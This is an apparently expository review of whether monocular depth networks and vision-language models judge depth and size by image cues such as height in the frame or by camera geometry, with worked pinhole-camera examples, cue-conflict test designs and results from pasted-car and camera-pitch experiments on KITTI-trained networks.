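# Whether vision networks estimate depth and size by shortcut cues or by three-dimensional geometry

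## What does a single image tell about depth and size, and what counts as a shortcut?

Monocular depth estimation is the task of estimating how far the visible points of a scene are from the camera, using a single photograph. Stereo cameras and laser scanners measure these distances more directly, but they add cost and hardware, so robots, driving systems and augmented-reality programs often use one ordinary camera. Researchers first applied deep neural networks to the task in 2014. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest networks learn from tens of millions of images and handle unfamiliar scenes far better than earlier ones. Estimating an object's real size is part of the same problem, because the number of pixels it covers depends on both its size and its distance.

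A good benchmark score doesn't show how a network reaches its estimates. Suppose a network estimates that a car is 20 metres away. It may have recovered the camera's height and angle, the plane of the road and the spot where the car stands. Or it may have learned a rule of thumb, such as that objects higher up in a road picture are usually farther away, without taking the camera into account. The two methods give nearly the same number on ordinary driving pictures, but different numbers when someone mounts the camera on a lorry, changes the lens or drives over the crest of a hill. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon argue for studying what depth networks have learned because it is otherwise hard to predict whether a network will still work at a different camera height.

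### Why one picture fits many scenes

The standard simplified camera is the pinhole camera, in which all light passes through one point on its way to the image. Let Z be the distance of a scene point along the viewing direction, X its offset to the side and Y its offset downwards, all in metres. Similar triangles then give its position in the picture, in pixels from the image centre:

x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z

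The constant f is the focal length, here in pixels. A longer lens has a larger f and enlarges everything in view. For an upright object of real height H, the same triangles give the apparent size, meaning its extent in the picture:

h = fH/Z

Height and distance enter this formula only as a ratio, so a toy car 15 cm high at 2 metres covers as many pixels as a real car 1.5 metres high at 20 metres. Whole scenes are ambiguous in the same way, because multiplying every length by ten, including the camera's height above the ground, leaves each ratio X/Z and Y/Z unchanged, and therefore the image too.

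Changing the overall scale is the simplest way to alter a scene without changing its image. Each pixel fixes a ray from the camera, and the surface that sent the light could lie anywhere along that ray. The textbook chapter *Single-view Geometry* illustrates this with one photograph reconstructed in three ways, as a man in a field, a group of floating objects, or a painting on the ground. All three reproduce the photograph when seen from the original viewpoint. Infinitely many other arrangements would too, though very few of them are plausible.

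The lens adds further uncertainty. A near scene through a wide-angle lens and a far scene through a telephoto lens can look alike, as Noor and Arifin (2026) point out in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, and an enlarged photograph exactly matches an ordinary photograph of a scene compressed in depth. Recovering distances in metres from an image therefore requires some knowledge from outside it, such as the usual size of cars, the height of the camera or the properties of the lens. Programmers wrote this knowledge into older programs as explicit assumptions. Networks learn it as statistical regularities in their training data, and an outsider cannot directly see which regularities a given network has learned.

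### Two routes from pixels to metres

The first route starts from an object of known size. Rearranging the formula for apparent size gives

Z = fH/h

To calculate an object's distance from its height in the image, a network needs the focal length, the object's height in pixels and its real height. In practice, getting the real height means recognising what kind of object it is. This method suits street scenes because cars, lorries and pedestrians each come in a fairly narrow range of sizes. Any error in the assumed height causes the same proportional error in distance. If a network mistakes a van 2 metres high for a car 1.5 metres high, it places the van at three quarters of its true distance.

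The second route ignores what the object is and looks at where it meets the ground. That meeting point in the picture is the ground contact point. Seen from a camera at height Y over flat ground, every point of the ground lies Y metres below the camera, so a level camera images it fY/Z pixels below the centre. As Z grows this offset shrinks towards zero, and the row that it approaches is the horizon. If the camera tips slightly up or down, the horizon and the ground points shift by about the same number of pixels, and the gap between them hardly changes. With y for the row of the contact point and y_h for the row of the horizon, counted downwards,

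Z = fY/(y − y_h)

This works for a fridge or a fallen tree as well as for a car, but it requires flat ground, an object that rests on it, a known camera height and a known horizon. A small error in the horizon can cause a large error in distance. With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.65 metres up, a contact point 20 pixels below the horizon is 59.4 metres away. Misplacing the horizon by 10 pixels, equivalent to a tilt of 0.8 degrees, can reduce the estimate to 39.6 metres.

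Dividing one formula by the other removes the focal length and gives the real height of the object:

H = Yh/(y − y_h)

Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2008) derived this relation in *Putting Objects in Perspective* to improve the detection of cars and pedestrians. The top of any object as tall as the camera's height above the ground appears exactly at the horizon, so the horizon marks camera height across the scene, and other objects can be measured against it. The relation is exact for a level camera and a good approximation for a slightly tilted one. Hoiem and colleagues list where it breaks down, in descending order of importance: objects that do not rest on the ground, very large tilts such as overhead views, and wide-angle lenses.

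*Single View Metrology*, by Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman, shows how much can be measured from a single image without outside knowledge. Their method uses the horizon of a reference plane and one vanishing point, for a direction not parallel to that plane, to recover distances between parallel planes up to a common scale factor. It does not need the camera's focal length or position. For example, it can determine that a door is 1.3 times as high as a fence, but not the height of either in metres. One known length, often the camera height, fixes the scale. Self-supervised depth methods, which learn without measured distances, often multiply their output by the ratio of the true camera height to the height implied by their depth map, as *Cross-Vehicle 3D Geometric Consistency for Self-Supervised Surround Depth Estimation on Articulated Vehicles* (2026) describes.

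On real roads, the values these formulas require can vary or be unknown. *The Earth ain't Flat* (2018) replaces the single flat ground with a separate patch of plane under each vehicle, so its reconstruction also works on steep roads. *GVDepth* (2024), a depth network for ground vehicles, takes the focal length, the centre row of the image, the camera height and the pitch as explicit inputs. For several driving datasets, the camera height and pitch were missing or unreliable and had to come from a new calibration. Even in KITTI, a collection of driving recordings used in much of the research on depth networks, the recovered pitch angles cluster around more than one value, a sign of inconsistent calibration between recording sequences.

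### A car on a flat road

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is mounted 1.65 metres above the road, like the cameras on the KITTI car, and a vehicle in the image meets the road 60 pixels below the horizon. The position formula gives a distance of 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres. If the vehicle is a car 1.5 metres high, it should span 720 × 1.5 / 19.8, or about 55 pixels, and the size formula gives the same distance from that span. Because the two formulas agree in an unaltered image, such images cannot show which one a network uses.

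If we cut the car out, shrink it to half its height and paste it back with its wheels on the same spot, it spans about 27 pixels. The size formula now gives a distance of 39.6 metres, while the position formula still gives 19.8 metres.

Both answers are geometrically consistent with the edited picture. By the relation of Hoiem and colleagues, an object 27 pixels high with its base 60 pixels below the horizon is 0.75 metres tall, so a half-size car at 19.8 metres fits. A full-size car at 39.6 metres also fits if it stands in a dip 1.65 metres below the level of the road. The flat road visible in the picture makes the small car more likely, but the rarity of half-size cars makes it less likely. A network that answers 19.8 metres has followed the car's position rather than its size, but this doesn't show whether it used geometry, because it would give the same answer if it had memorised which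 image row goes with which distance.

### The other pictorial cues

A cue is any measurable feature of the picture that carries information about depth or size. Besides apparent size and height in the image, the lists in van Dijk and de Croon and in Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), *DepthCues*, both drawn from research on human vision, contain the following:

- Occlusion: a nearer object hides part of what lies behind it, which gives the order of the two but no distance.
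- Texture gradient: gravel, grass or brickwork looks finer and denser as it recedes.
- Linear perspective: parallel lines, such as the edges of a road, converge towards a vanishing point.
- Shading and shadow: brightness varies with the angle of a surface to the light, and a cast shadow helps to place an object and show its orientation.
- Blur: objects in front of or behind the plane of focus lose sharpness.
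- Haze: over kilometres, air lowers contrast and adds a bluish tint.

How useful these cues are depends on the setting. For driving images, van Dijk and de Croon expected only apparent size and height in the image to matter much. KITTI's resolution is too low for fine texture and blur, its range of distances is too short for haze, and they judged the remaining cues less relevant to an obstacle's distance. Linear perspective still helps to locate the horizon row that the position formula needs, because the vanishing point of lines on the ground, such as road edges, lies on the horizon. Danier and colleagues also rely on the link between the horizon and height in the image, which they call elevation. They test for this cue by checking whether the horizon's position can be recovered from a network's internal features.

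### When a cue becomes a shortcut

The term shortcut became common through work on image classification. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which every star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performs at chance when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned their locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would each have separated the training pictures, so testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule the network learned.

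The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as reliance on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but correlated with the answer, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Height in the image, as a depth cue, does not fit that definition, because on flat ground it determines distance and any correct method would use it. The survey adds that which features are relevant depends on the task, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition.

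Defining a shortcut by how a network uses a cue removes the difficulty for depth and size. A network takes a shortcut when it uses a cue without the quantities that make the cue valid, so its estimates work on typical images but fail when the hidden assumptions don't hold. Geometric inference combines measurements in the image with the camera parameters and the layout of the scene, and its estimates change correctly when either of these changes. Every estimate from a single image uses cues, so finding that a network responds to an object's vertical position in the image does little to show which method it uses. The open questions are whether the network also uses the horizon, the camera height and the focal length, and whether its estimates change by the right amount when these change.

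In every row of the table below, the car from the example is 19.8 metres away. The last two columns give the results of the size and position formulas with their constants kept at the original values: a focal length of 720 pixels, a camera height of 1.65 metres, a fixed horizon row and a car height of 1.5 metres.

| What changes | Apparent size | Contact point below the usual horizon row | Estimate from size | Estimate from position |
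|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 px | 60 px | 19.8 m | 19.8 m |
| Focal length doubles | 109 px | 120 px | 9.9 m | 9.9 m |
| Camera rises to 2.2 m | 55 px | 80 px | 19.8 m | 14.9 m |
| Car stands 0.55 m below the road at the camera | 55 px | 80 px | 19.8 m | 14.9 m |
| Camera tips up by 0.8 degrees | 55 px | 70 px | 19.8 m | 17.0 m |
| The vehicle is a van 2 m high | 73 px | 60 px | 14.9 m | 19.8 m |

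Each frozen formula is correct for one camera and one kind of scene, and each fails in a different set of rows. Full geometric inference would return 19.8 metres in every case, but only if the picture contains evidence of what changed. Converging lines are evidence of a tilt, and objects of familiar size are evidence of a raised camera. If a car is known to be 1.5 metres high, appears 55 pixels tall and has its base 80 pixels below the horizon, the camera must be about 2.2 metres up. Without such evidence, a network can be right only if someone supplies the missing value. A network could also use partial geometry, for example by tracking the horizon from picture to picture while assuming the same camera height for all of them.

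Training data can encourage a network to treat camera height and horizon position as constants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how people collected the data, and height in the image involves both. Projection makes objects on level ground appear closer to the horizon as they get farther away, in any photograph taken from above the ground. But the horizon stays near the same row and the camera stays 1.65 metres up only because the images were all taken from one car. Viewpoints in ordinary snapshots also vary less than one might expect. When Hoiem and colleagues estimated viewpoints for a set of outdoor photographs, the most likely camera height was 1.67 metres, about the eye level of an adult man, and the most likely horizon position was the middle of the picture. A network that had learned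 those two values would do reasonably well on ordinary snapshots without locating the horizon.

The usual way to expose a shortcut is to test cases where the cue and the correct answer disagree. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robots that follow verbal instructions. In training, one visual cue always accompanies task A and another accompanies task B. The test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The halved car applies the same idea to depth, except that size and position both bear on distance, whereas the robot's cue has no bearing on its task. Putting size and position in conflict shows which one the network follows. An experimenter has to change the camera or the ground to find out whether the network accounts for the conditions under which that cue is valid.

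### Order, metres and layout

How much a test requires also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Depth order, meaning which of two things is nearer, requires the least. On level ground, an object's vertical position in the image gives this order without any knowledge of camera height or focal length, so a network can get a perfect score with a shortcut. Correct layout means that the angles and proportions between parts of the scene are correct, even if the overall scale is wrong. Metric depth, the distance in metres, requires the most outside knowledge.

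If three objects are 20, 40 and 80 metres away, a network that estimates 10, 20 and 40 metres gets the order and proportions right but every distance wrong. Estimates of 20, 30 and 35 metres keep the order and get the nearest distance exactly right, but they compress the space behind that object. Estimates of 30, 50 and 90 metres are each ten metres too large, yet many evaluations of relative depth, which gives only order or proportion, would score them as perfect. Liu and colleagues explain that a common form of relative depth leaves both an overall scale and an added constant undetermined, so estimates are scored after choosing the scale and constant that best fit the true depths. The added constant still distorts the layout, because it places the second object 1.7 times as far away as the first instead of twice as far.

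Correct depth does not guarantee correct size either. An object's real height is its height in the image times its distance, divided by the focal length, so a network with a perfect depth map that uses a focal length 20 percent too long will underestimate the height of every object by about 17 percent.

### The networks

Depth networks take one image and output a depth value for each pixel, after training on laser measurements, rendered scenes, stereo pairs or video. Noor and Arifin distinguish networks that receive the camera's settings, such as Metric3D, from those that predict the settings, such as Depth Pro, and those that work from pixels alone, such as the metric versions of Depth Anything.

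General vision encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, are trained without depth labels to turn an image into numerical features that other programs can use. They don't output distances, so researchers freeze the encoder and train a small additional model, called a probe, to predict a known quantity from its features. Danier and colleagues did this in their comparison of 20 pre-trained vision models.

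Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so one can ask them directly which of two objects is closer or how tall a tree is. The first question tests only depth order, and the answer to either depends on how the model handles the question as well as on what it has extracted from the image.

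## How can a test separate shortcuts from geometry?

A test can separate shortcuts from geometry only on pictures where the two give different answers, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of those. Their number depends on the cue's validity, the rate at which it agrees with the truth in a given collection of pictures. CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, includes 600 photographs in which the task is to pick which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) reports that the object whose outline box reaches lower in the frame is the closer one in 85.3 percent of them. A program that compared only the bottom edges of the boxes would therefore score 85.3 percent, and so would a program that recovered the geometry but erred at random on 14.7 percent of the items. On the 88 photographs where the lower object is the farther one, the box program would get none right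 and the geometric program about 75.

Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one group of questions falls. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorted the depth questions of another benchmark, EmbSpatial-Bench, by whether the farther object appears higher in the picture. It appears higher in 80.9 percent of the questions, lower in 10.7 percent, and at nearly the same height as the other object in the rest. After further training on two million spatial examples, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 54.7 to 60.9 percent on the "higher" group and fell from 32.6 to 24.0 percent on the "lower" group. Its accuracy over both groups together rose because the "higher" group is more than seven times as large.

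A cue's validity is a property of a collection of pictures rather than of a network, and it varies between collections. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined pairs of objects in SUN RGB-D, a set of photographs with depth readings from a sensor. The lower object was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs that differed clearly in vertical position, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1 percent of pairs that differed clearly in size. A network trained on similar photographs would therefore gain much more from a shortcut based on vertical position than from one based on size.

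### The steps of a cue-conflict test

A cue-conflict test uses pictures made so that a shortcut cue favours the wrong answer. The experimenter first defines the cue in pixels. Zou and Marttinen define apparent size as the number of pixels an object covers, and height in the image as the row of that region's centre. They then fix the distances of two objects and change the size or position of either one until the cue favours the wrong object. The objects in their rendered rooms need not stand on the floor, so an object can move up or down in the picture while its distance stays the same. The floor pattern, walls, haze and lighting still give correct information about depth, because without such information we could learn little about the network from a wrong answer.

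The last step is to compare accuracy between conditions. In Zou and Marttinen's consistent condition, the closer object is both larger and lower in the image. In the size-conflict condition, it is smaller, and the two objects' centres are at the same height to within one pixel. In the height-conflict condition, it is higher, and the two objects' areas match to within 3 percent. In the decorrelated condition, the closer object is equally likely to be larger or smaller, and higher or lower, so neither cue predicts the answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy that hypothetical observers would reach on two-choice questions.

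| Observer | Consistent | Conflict | Decorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cue | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always recovers the true depth | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovers depth, with 20 percent random errors | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Follows the cue half the time, true depth otherwise | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A score of 50 percent under conflict fits both the guesser and the observer that follows the cue half the time, and only the other two columns distinguish them. In these scenes, the drop from the consistent condition to size conflict measures two changes together, because size becomes misleading and height stops helping.

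### From human vision to texture and shape

The method comes from research on human perception, where experimenters can vary what a person sees and record only the response. Van Dijk and de Croon treat their depth network the same way, and review several of the human experiments. Sousa and colleagues asked people to judge the distance of cubes of different sizes, and found that apparent size influenced the judgements even though nobody knew the true sizes and other cues were available. Ooi and colleagues had people wear prism glasses that shifted the visual field, and found that they judged an object's distance by its angle below eye level, where they expected the horizon to be. Epstein found that the cue from height in the visual field reverses against a ceiling-like background, so that lower objects look farther away. People therefore combine height with some of the context that makes it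 a valid cue.

Human vision researchers also learned to control how much the cues conflict. In *Cue recruitment for judgements of motion-in-depth*, Murray and Goutcher (2019) showed people a moving surface whose image size and binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views, implied speeds 4.8 centimetres per second apart. With a small, known conflict, the shift in perceived speed indicates how much weight each cue gets. Large conflicts can change how the observer interprets the scene. *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth* describes conflicts between the same two cues that make an object appear to change its physical size. The half-size car in the previous section poses the same problem for depth networks.

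Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, applied the method to image classifiers. They first tried removing texture by turning photographs of objects into silhouettes and outline drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but the unfamiliar style might have been the cause, since the networks had never seen such drawings in training. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22.1 percent of the time.

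Later work found two weaknesses in this experiment that also matter for depth tests. The first is that the result depends on the strength of the cues. Style transfer spreads texture over the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) blanked the background and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned, so part of the measured preference reflects how much texture the images contain.

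The other weakness is the score, a ratio that leaves out every answer matching neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8 percent of its answers matching the shape and 2 percent the texture gets the same ratio as one with 80 and 20 percent. The shape ratio can also rise only because the model has become worse at recognising texture. Asking which of two objects is closer avoids leaving answers out, but researchers still need to report accuracy alongside preference.

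### Pasting, rendering and selecting

Experimenters have built depth conflicts in three ways. In the first, Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into others, choosing lanes and viewing directions that kept the result plausible. To move a car to k times its original distance, they divided both its apparent size and the gap between its ground contact point and the horizon by k. The car in the earlier example is 55 pixels tall and meets the road 60 pixels below the horizon, so at 1.5 times the distance it should be about 37 pixels tall and meet the road 40 pixels below the horizon. In the control pictures, both its size and position change. In one set of test pictures, only the position changes, so the car meets the road 40 pixels below the horizon but is still 55 pixels tall. In the other set, only the size changes, so the car is 37 pixels tall but still meets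 the road 60 pixels below the horizon. They repeated this at distances up to three times the original, in steps of 0.1 times the original distance.

Pasting a car into a real photograph keeps the road, lighting and look of the original and lets the experimenter set the car's size and position independently. It doesn't control the seam around the car or how well the car matches the surrounding light. The control pictures contain the same kind of seam, so if a network's estimates are right on those pictures but shift when only the size changes, the seam alone cannot explain the shift. Pasting also leaves the true distance undefined in the conflicting pictures, so the experiment can show which cue the estimate follows but not whether the estimate is right.

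Rendering a scene gives the exact distance of every object and lets the experimenter control everything else. Min and colleagues built a corridor whose floor, walls and ceiling are symmetric about the camera's line of sight. Two objects stay at fixed depths while each moves through 16 positions around the corridor's cross-section, giving 256 arrangements with the same correct answer. However, rendered scenes like these look unlike the photographs a network learned from. The experimenter also has less control than it seems, because some conflicts between a picture cue and the true geometry rarely occur by chance. Dan's benchmark tests true-or-false judgements about blocks, balls and cones on a plane, including whether two of them touch. For four of the five relations it covers, the picture cue agreed with the truth on 82 to 99 percent of randomly generated statements, so Dan had to steer the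 generator towards the exceptions. In every item where the cue for touching is wrong, a third object hides the point of contact, which makes the item hard for any observer to judge.

A test can avoid artificial pictures by using rare photographs in which a cue conflicts with the true depth. Zou and Marttinen searched SUN RGB-D for pairs of objects whose sensor depths differed by at least 0.4 metres and a factor of 1.2. In a size conflict, the closer object covers at most 80 percent of the farther one's area, and their centres are within 6 percent of the image height of each other. They found 209 size conflicts and 144 height conflicts. These pairs show how a network behaves on real scenes, but occlusion, texture and familiar size vary freely from pair to pair, and natural conflicts tend to be milder than rendered ones. The samples can also be small. In the 3-D part of CV-Bench, Min and colleagues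 found only 65 items on which the farther object is clearly lower in the image, so an accuracy near 50 percent is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

### The shortcut gap

Dan summarises a cue-conflict test in one number. Let Y be the true answer, H the answer that the cue suggests and M the model's answer. The shortcut gap is

g = P(M=Y | H=Y) − P(M=Y | H≠Y)

or accuracy on cue-right items minus accuracy on cue-wrong items, usually in percentage points. It is 0 for an observer whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether the cue is right, and 100 for one that always follows the cue.

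OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 600 of Dan's items, half of them cue-right and half cue-wrong. It got 288 of the 300 cue-right items correct (96.0 percent) and 183 of the 300 cue-wrong items (61.0 percent), a gap of 35 points. A correct answer agrees with the cue on a cue-right item, and a wrong answer agrees with it on a cue-wrong item with two possible answers. GPT-5.5 answered 117 cue-wrong items incorrectly, so its answers agreed with the cue on 288 + 117 = 405 of the 600 items, or 67.5 percent. On any two-answer test with equal numbers of cue-right and cue-wrong items, a gap of g points means that 50 + g/2 percent of the answers agree with the cue.

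Agreement with the cue is misleading when the test items are unbalanced. If the cue were right on 85.3 percent of the items and the two accuracies stayed the same, the gap would still be 35 points, but agreement would rise to 87.6 percent. Even a model that never made a mistake would agree with the cue on 85.3 percent of items. For unbalanced photographs, Dan therefore uses a method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which compares the correlation between the answers and the cue with the correlation between the truth and the cue. The model has used the cue beyond its validity only if its answers follow the cue more closely than the truth does. Some reliance on a cue that is usually right is sensible on ordinary photographs.

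Dan also balances true and false statements within the cue-right and cue-wrong halves. A model that always answered "true" would score 50 percent on each half, so a habit of answering "true" cannot cause a gap between them. GPT-5.5 does not only read the cue, because that would give 50 percent accuracy overall and it scored 78.5 percent. Its gap shows that its errors are related to the cue, but cue-wrong items can also be harder for other reasons, which need separate checks.

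### Removing a cue, grading it, or changing the camera

Removing a cue tests whether a network needs it. In their paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. Once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint, the rats could no longer do it. If a network still performs well after a cue is removed, it does not depend on that cue alone.

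Removing a cue and putting it in conflict with another can give different results for the same kind of network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed the texture in photographs and found that a ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. It kept only 28 percent when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They conclude that a network may prefer a cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, without depending on it in ordinary pictures. However, the shuffling was a stronger manipulation than the smoothing. By their measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while smoothing left about half of the texture. For depth, a network that follows height over size in a conflict might still estimate depth well when height is uninformative.

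The reverse procedure starts with no cue and adds one. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) place five objects of the same kind on a level surface, one of them larger and farther away or smaller and nearer, and position the camera so that all five seem equally distant. Raising the camera then adds height in the image as a cue, and moving it sideways adds occlusion. Accuracy above chance on the views without a cue would show that the network can get the answer from something else. If accuracy rises when a single cue is added, the network can use that cue. If accuracy doesn't rise, the result is less informative, because the network might use the cue only in combination with others.

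Testing a cue at several strengths guards against conclusions based on a few extreme pictures. Zou and Marttinen keep two objects at fixed distances, enlarge the farther one step by step, and record how often a model calls it the closer one. If that rate rises gradually, the errors are not limited to the most bizarre scenes. But size and height have different units, so comparing the steepness of their curves cannot show which cue matters more.

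None of these designs directly tests whether a network accounts for the camera. A direct test needs a change to the picture whose correct effect is known exactly. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped the same photograph at different heights, which moves the horizon by up to 30 pixels and imitates a camera tilted by 2 to 3 degrees. If the crop moves the horizon by 20 pixels, the horizon implied by the network's depth map should also move by 20 pixels. A network that assumes a fixed camera would leave it where it was, and a shift of 10 pixels would mean that the network corrects for half the tilt.

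Cropping the middle of a photograph and enlarging it to full size is equivalent to using a longer focal length, so the effect is equally exact. The predicted distance to every remaining point should stay the same, and Noor and Arifin use this to test metric depth networks without any measured depths. A network that relies on apparent size alone would halve the distances after a twofold enlargement. If a network fails the test, it does not take full account of the camera, provided that controls rule out the blur from enlargement as the cause. Passing is weaker evidence, because a network that returned 20 metres for every pixel of every picture would also pass. Noor and Arifin therefore also report errors against measured depths.

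## Do depth networks trained on driving scenes use an object's size or its position on the ground?

In the first experiments on this question, van Dijk and de Croon found that four depth networks trained on driving scenes estimated an object's depth from its position on the road and ignored its apparent size. The four were MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner, which other groups had published in 2017 and 2018. MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from single-camera video, and Semodepth from a mixture of stereo pairs and laser measurements. All four are much older than the networks that now learn from tens of millions of images, so the results may not describe current systems.

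### Cars pasted into KITTI streets

The table applies the three conditions of van Dijk and de Croon's pasted-car test to the car from the earlier example, which starts 19.8 metres away. Each row changes the car's size, its position in the image, or both to match a car three times as far away.

| What changes | Apparent size | Contact point below horizon | Distance from size | Distance from position | What the four networks did |
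|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 18 px | 20 px | 59.4 m | 59.4 m | Three followed the change; LKVOLearner overestimated it |
| Position only | 55 px | 20 px | 19.8 m | 59.4 m | All roughly followed the position |
| Size only | 18 px | 60 px | 59.4 m | 19.8 m | No estimate changed |

Van Dijk and de Croon take the network's distance estimate from a small flat patch around a car's headlights or tail lights, because an average over the whole car would mix its near and far ends. The length a network estimates for a car probably depends on the car's apparent size, so shrinking the car could change the average even if the estimated distance to its rear stayed the same.

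The networks were less accurate when only the position changed. MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner slightly overestimated the distance and Semodepth underestimated it, and MonoDepth's estimates varied more from picture to picture than in the control images. Apparent size may therefore have some influence. But a car placed at three times the distance without being shrunk in the image looks 4.5 metres tall against the road and hides much more of the scene behind it. Either effect could disturb an estimate even if the network had not measured the car's size.

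The size-only result is clearer. It shows that the networks didn't calculate distance from apparent size by assuming a standard car height. This doesn't establish whether they used geometry, so van Dijk and de Croon also tested changes in the camera's angle.

### Camera pitch

To check whether a network accounts for pitch, the camera's tilt up or down, van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon with the one implied by its depth map, which they located from the disparity of the road. Disparity is the sideways shift of a point between the two images of a stereo pair, and for cameras a distance B apart it equals fB/Z. Inserting the position formula for flat ground gives

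disparity = (B/Y)(y − y_h)

Disparity on the road falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the horizon. The horizon was therefore located by fitting a line to the disparities at the bottom centre of the depth map, where the road usually is, using a method that disregards outliers, and extending that line to zero.

Their first test used unmodified KITTI images, in which sloping ground and suspension movement shift the true horizon by up to about 10 pixels either way. They compared the horizon in MonoDepth's output with the one calculated from the car's laser scanner. The slope of the relation was 0.60, so a true shift of 10 pixels corresponded to an average shift of 6 pixels in the depth map. The points were widely scattered, with a correlation of 0.50. Random errors in the laser-based horizon would also lower the slope, so this test alone could understate how well the network tracks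 the horizon.

The second test used the shifted crops described earlier, seven per photograph, and measured shifts from the horizon in the central crop's depth map. It needed no laser data, because the cropping fixed each true shift exactly. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon compare estimated with true shifts across 194 images and report a slope of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.92. The published version adds the other three networks, which also underestimated the shift.

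In the running example, a slope of about 0.7 leaves 3 pixels of a 10-pixel shift uncorrected. If the picture shifts down, the car's contact point is effectively 63 pixels below the horizon instead of 60, and the position formula gives 18.9 metres instead of 19.8. If the picture shifts up, the formula gives 20.8 metres. With no correction, the estimates would be 17.0 and 23.8 metres. The same 3 pixels cause a larger error at long range, where the estimate for a car 59.4 metres away would be 51.7 or 69.9 metres.

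These figures hold only if a network corrects the distance of cars as well as it corrects the road, which the horizon measurement cannot show. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore also measured the disparity of obstacles in the shifted crops. Cropping doesn't change an obstacle's distance, so its estimated disparity should stay constant, but the estimates changed with the shift. According to their conference poster, they tested only MonoDepth and Semodepth because the other two networks predict depth only up to an unknown scale.

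They take this result to suggest that the networks use an obstacle's position in the picture rather than its distance from the horizon. That goes a little further than the evidence. The result shows that the networks don't fully correct for each shift, but a network that corrected for 70 percent of it would also give disparities that change with the crop.

### Camera roll

Roll is the camera's rotation about its viewing direction, which makes the horizon slope. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated roll by cutting tilted crops from the photographs, at angles of up to 10 degrees either way. On a flat road seen by a level camera, all points with the same disparity lie on one horizontal line, and rolling the camera tilts that line by the same angle. They selected a thin band of disparities from each depth map and measured its tilt with a line detector.

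All four networks responded to the roll but underestimated it. The poster illustrates this bias with an ordinary scene in which tree trunks lean in the photograph but are upright in the disparity map.

### Does partial correction count as geometry?

The slope would be 0 if MonoDepth assumed a fixed horizon and 1 if it corrected fully for the camera's pitch. Its slopes of 0.60 and 0.71 show that it uses some evidence of pitch in the image, such as converging road edges, but corrects for pitch only partly. The poster's summary that the networks "assume a fixed camera pose" is therefore too strong.

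Partial correction can even be the best policy for the training data. Suppose the true horizon varies around its usual row with standard deviation s, and the network can read the horizon from a picture only with an error of standard deviation e. The estimate with the smallest average squared error then moves by a fraction

s² / (s² + e²)

of the apparent shift. A slope of 0.71 would follow if e were about 0.64 times s. A network could arrive at such a compromise simply by reducing its training error on KITTI, where the horizon moves little and its usual row is a good guess. Van Dijk and de Croon did not measure e, so this is a possible explanation and not an established one.

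Even if the value of s is correct, it comes from one car with one camera mounting. On a vehicle whose camera points 3 degrees lower, the usual row is wrong in every picture, and the compromise becomes a constant bias. The networks therefore use part of the geometry but combine it with an assumption about the camera that works like a shortcut.

Van Dijk and de Croon did not test the effect of camera height. Cropping an image cannot imitate raising the camera, because raising it shifts nearby ground points much more within the image than distant ones.

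### How MonoDepth finds an obstacle

The position formula works for any object on the ground, so a network that uses it should be able to estimate the distance of objects absent from its training images. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog into street scenes. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in place of both. MonoDepth had failed to detect the objects, which a network must do before it can use their contact points with the ground.

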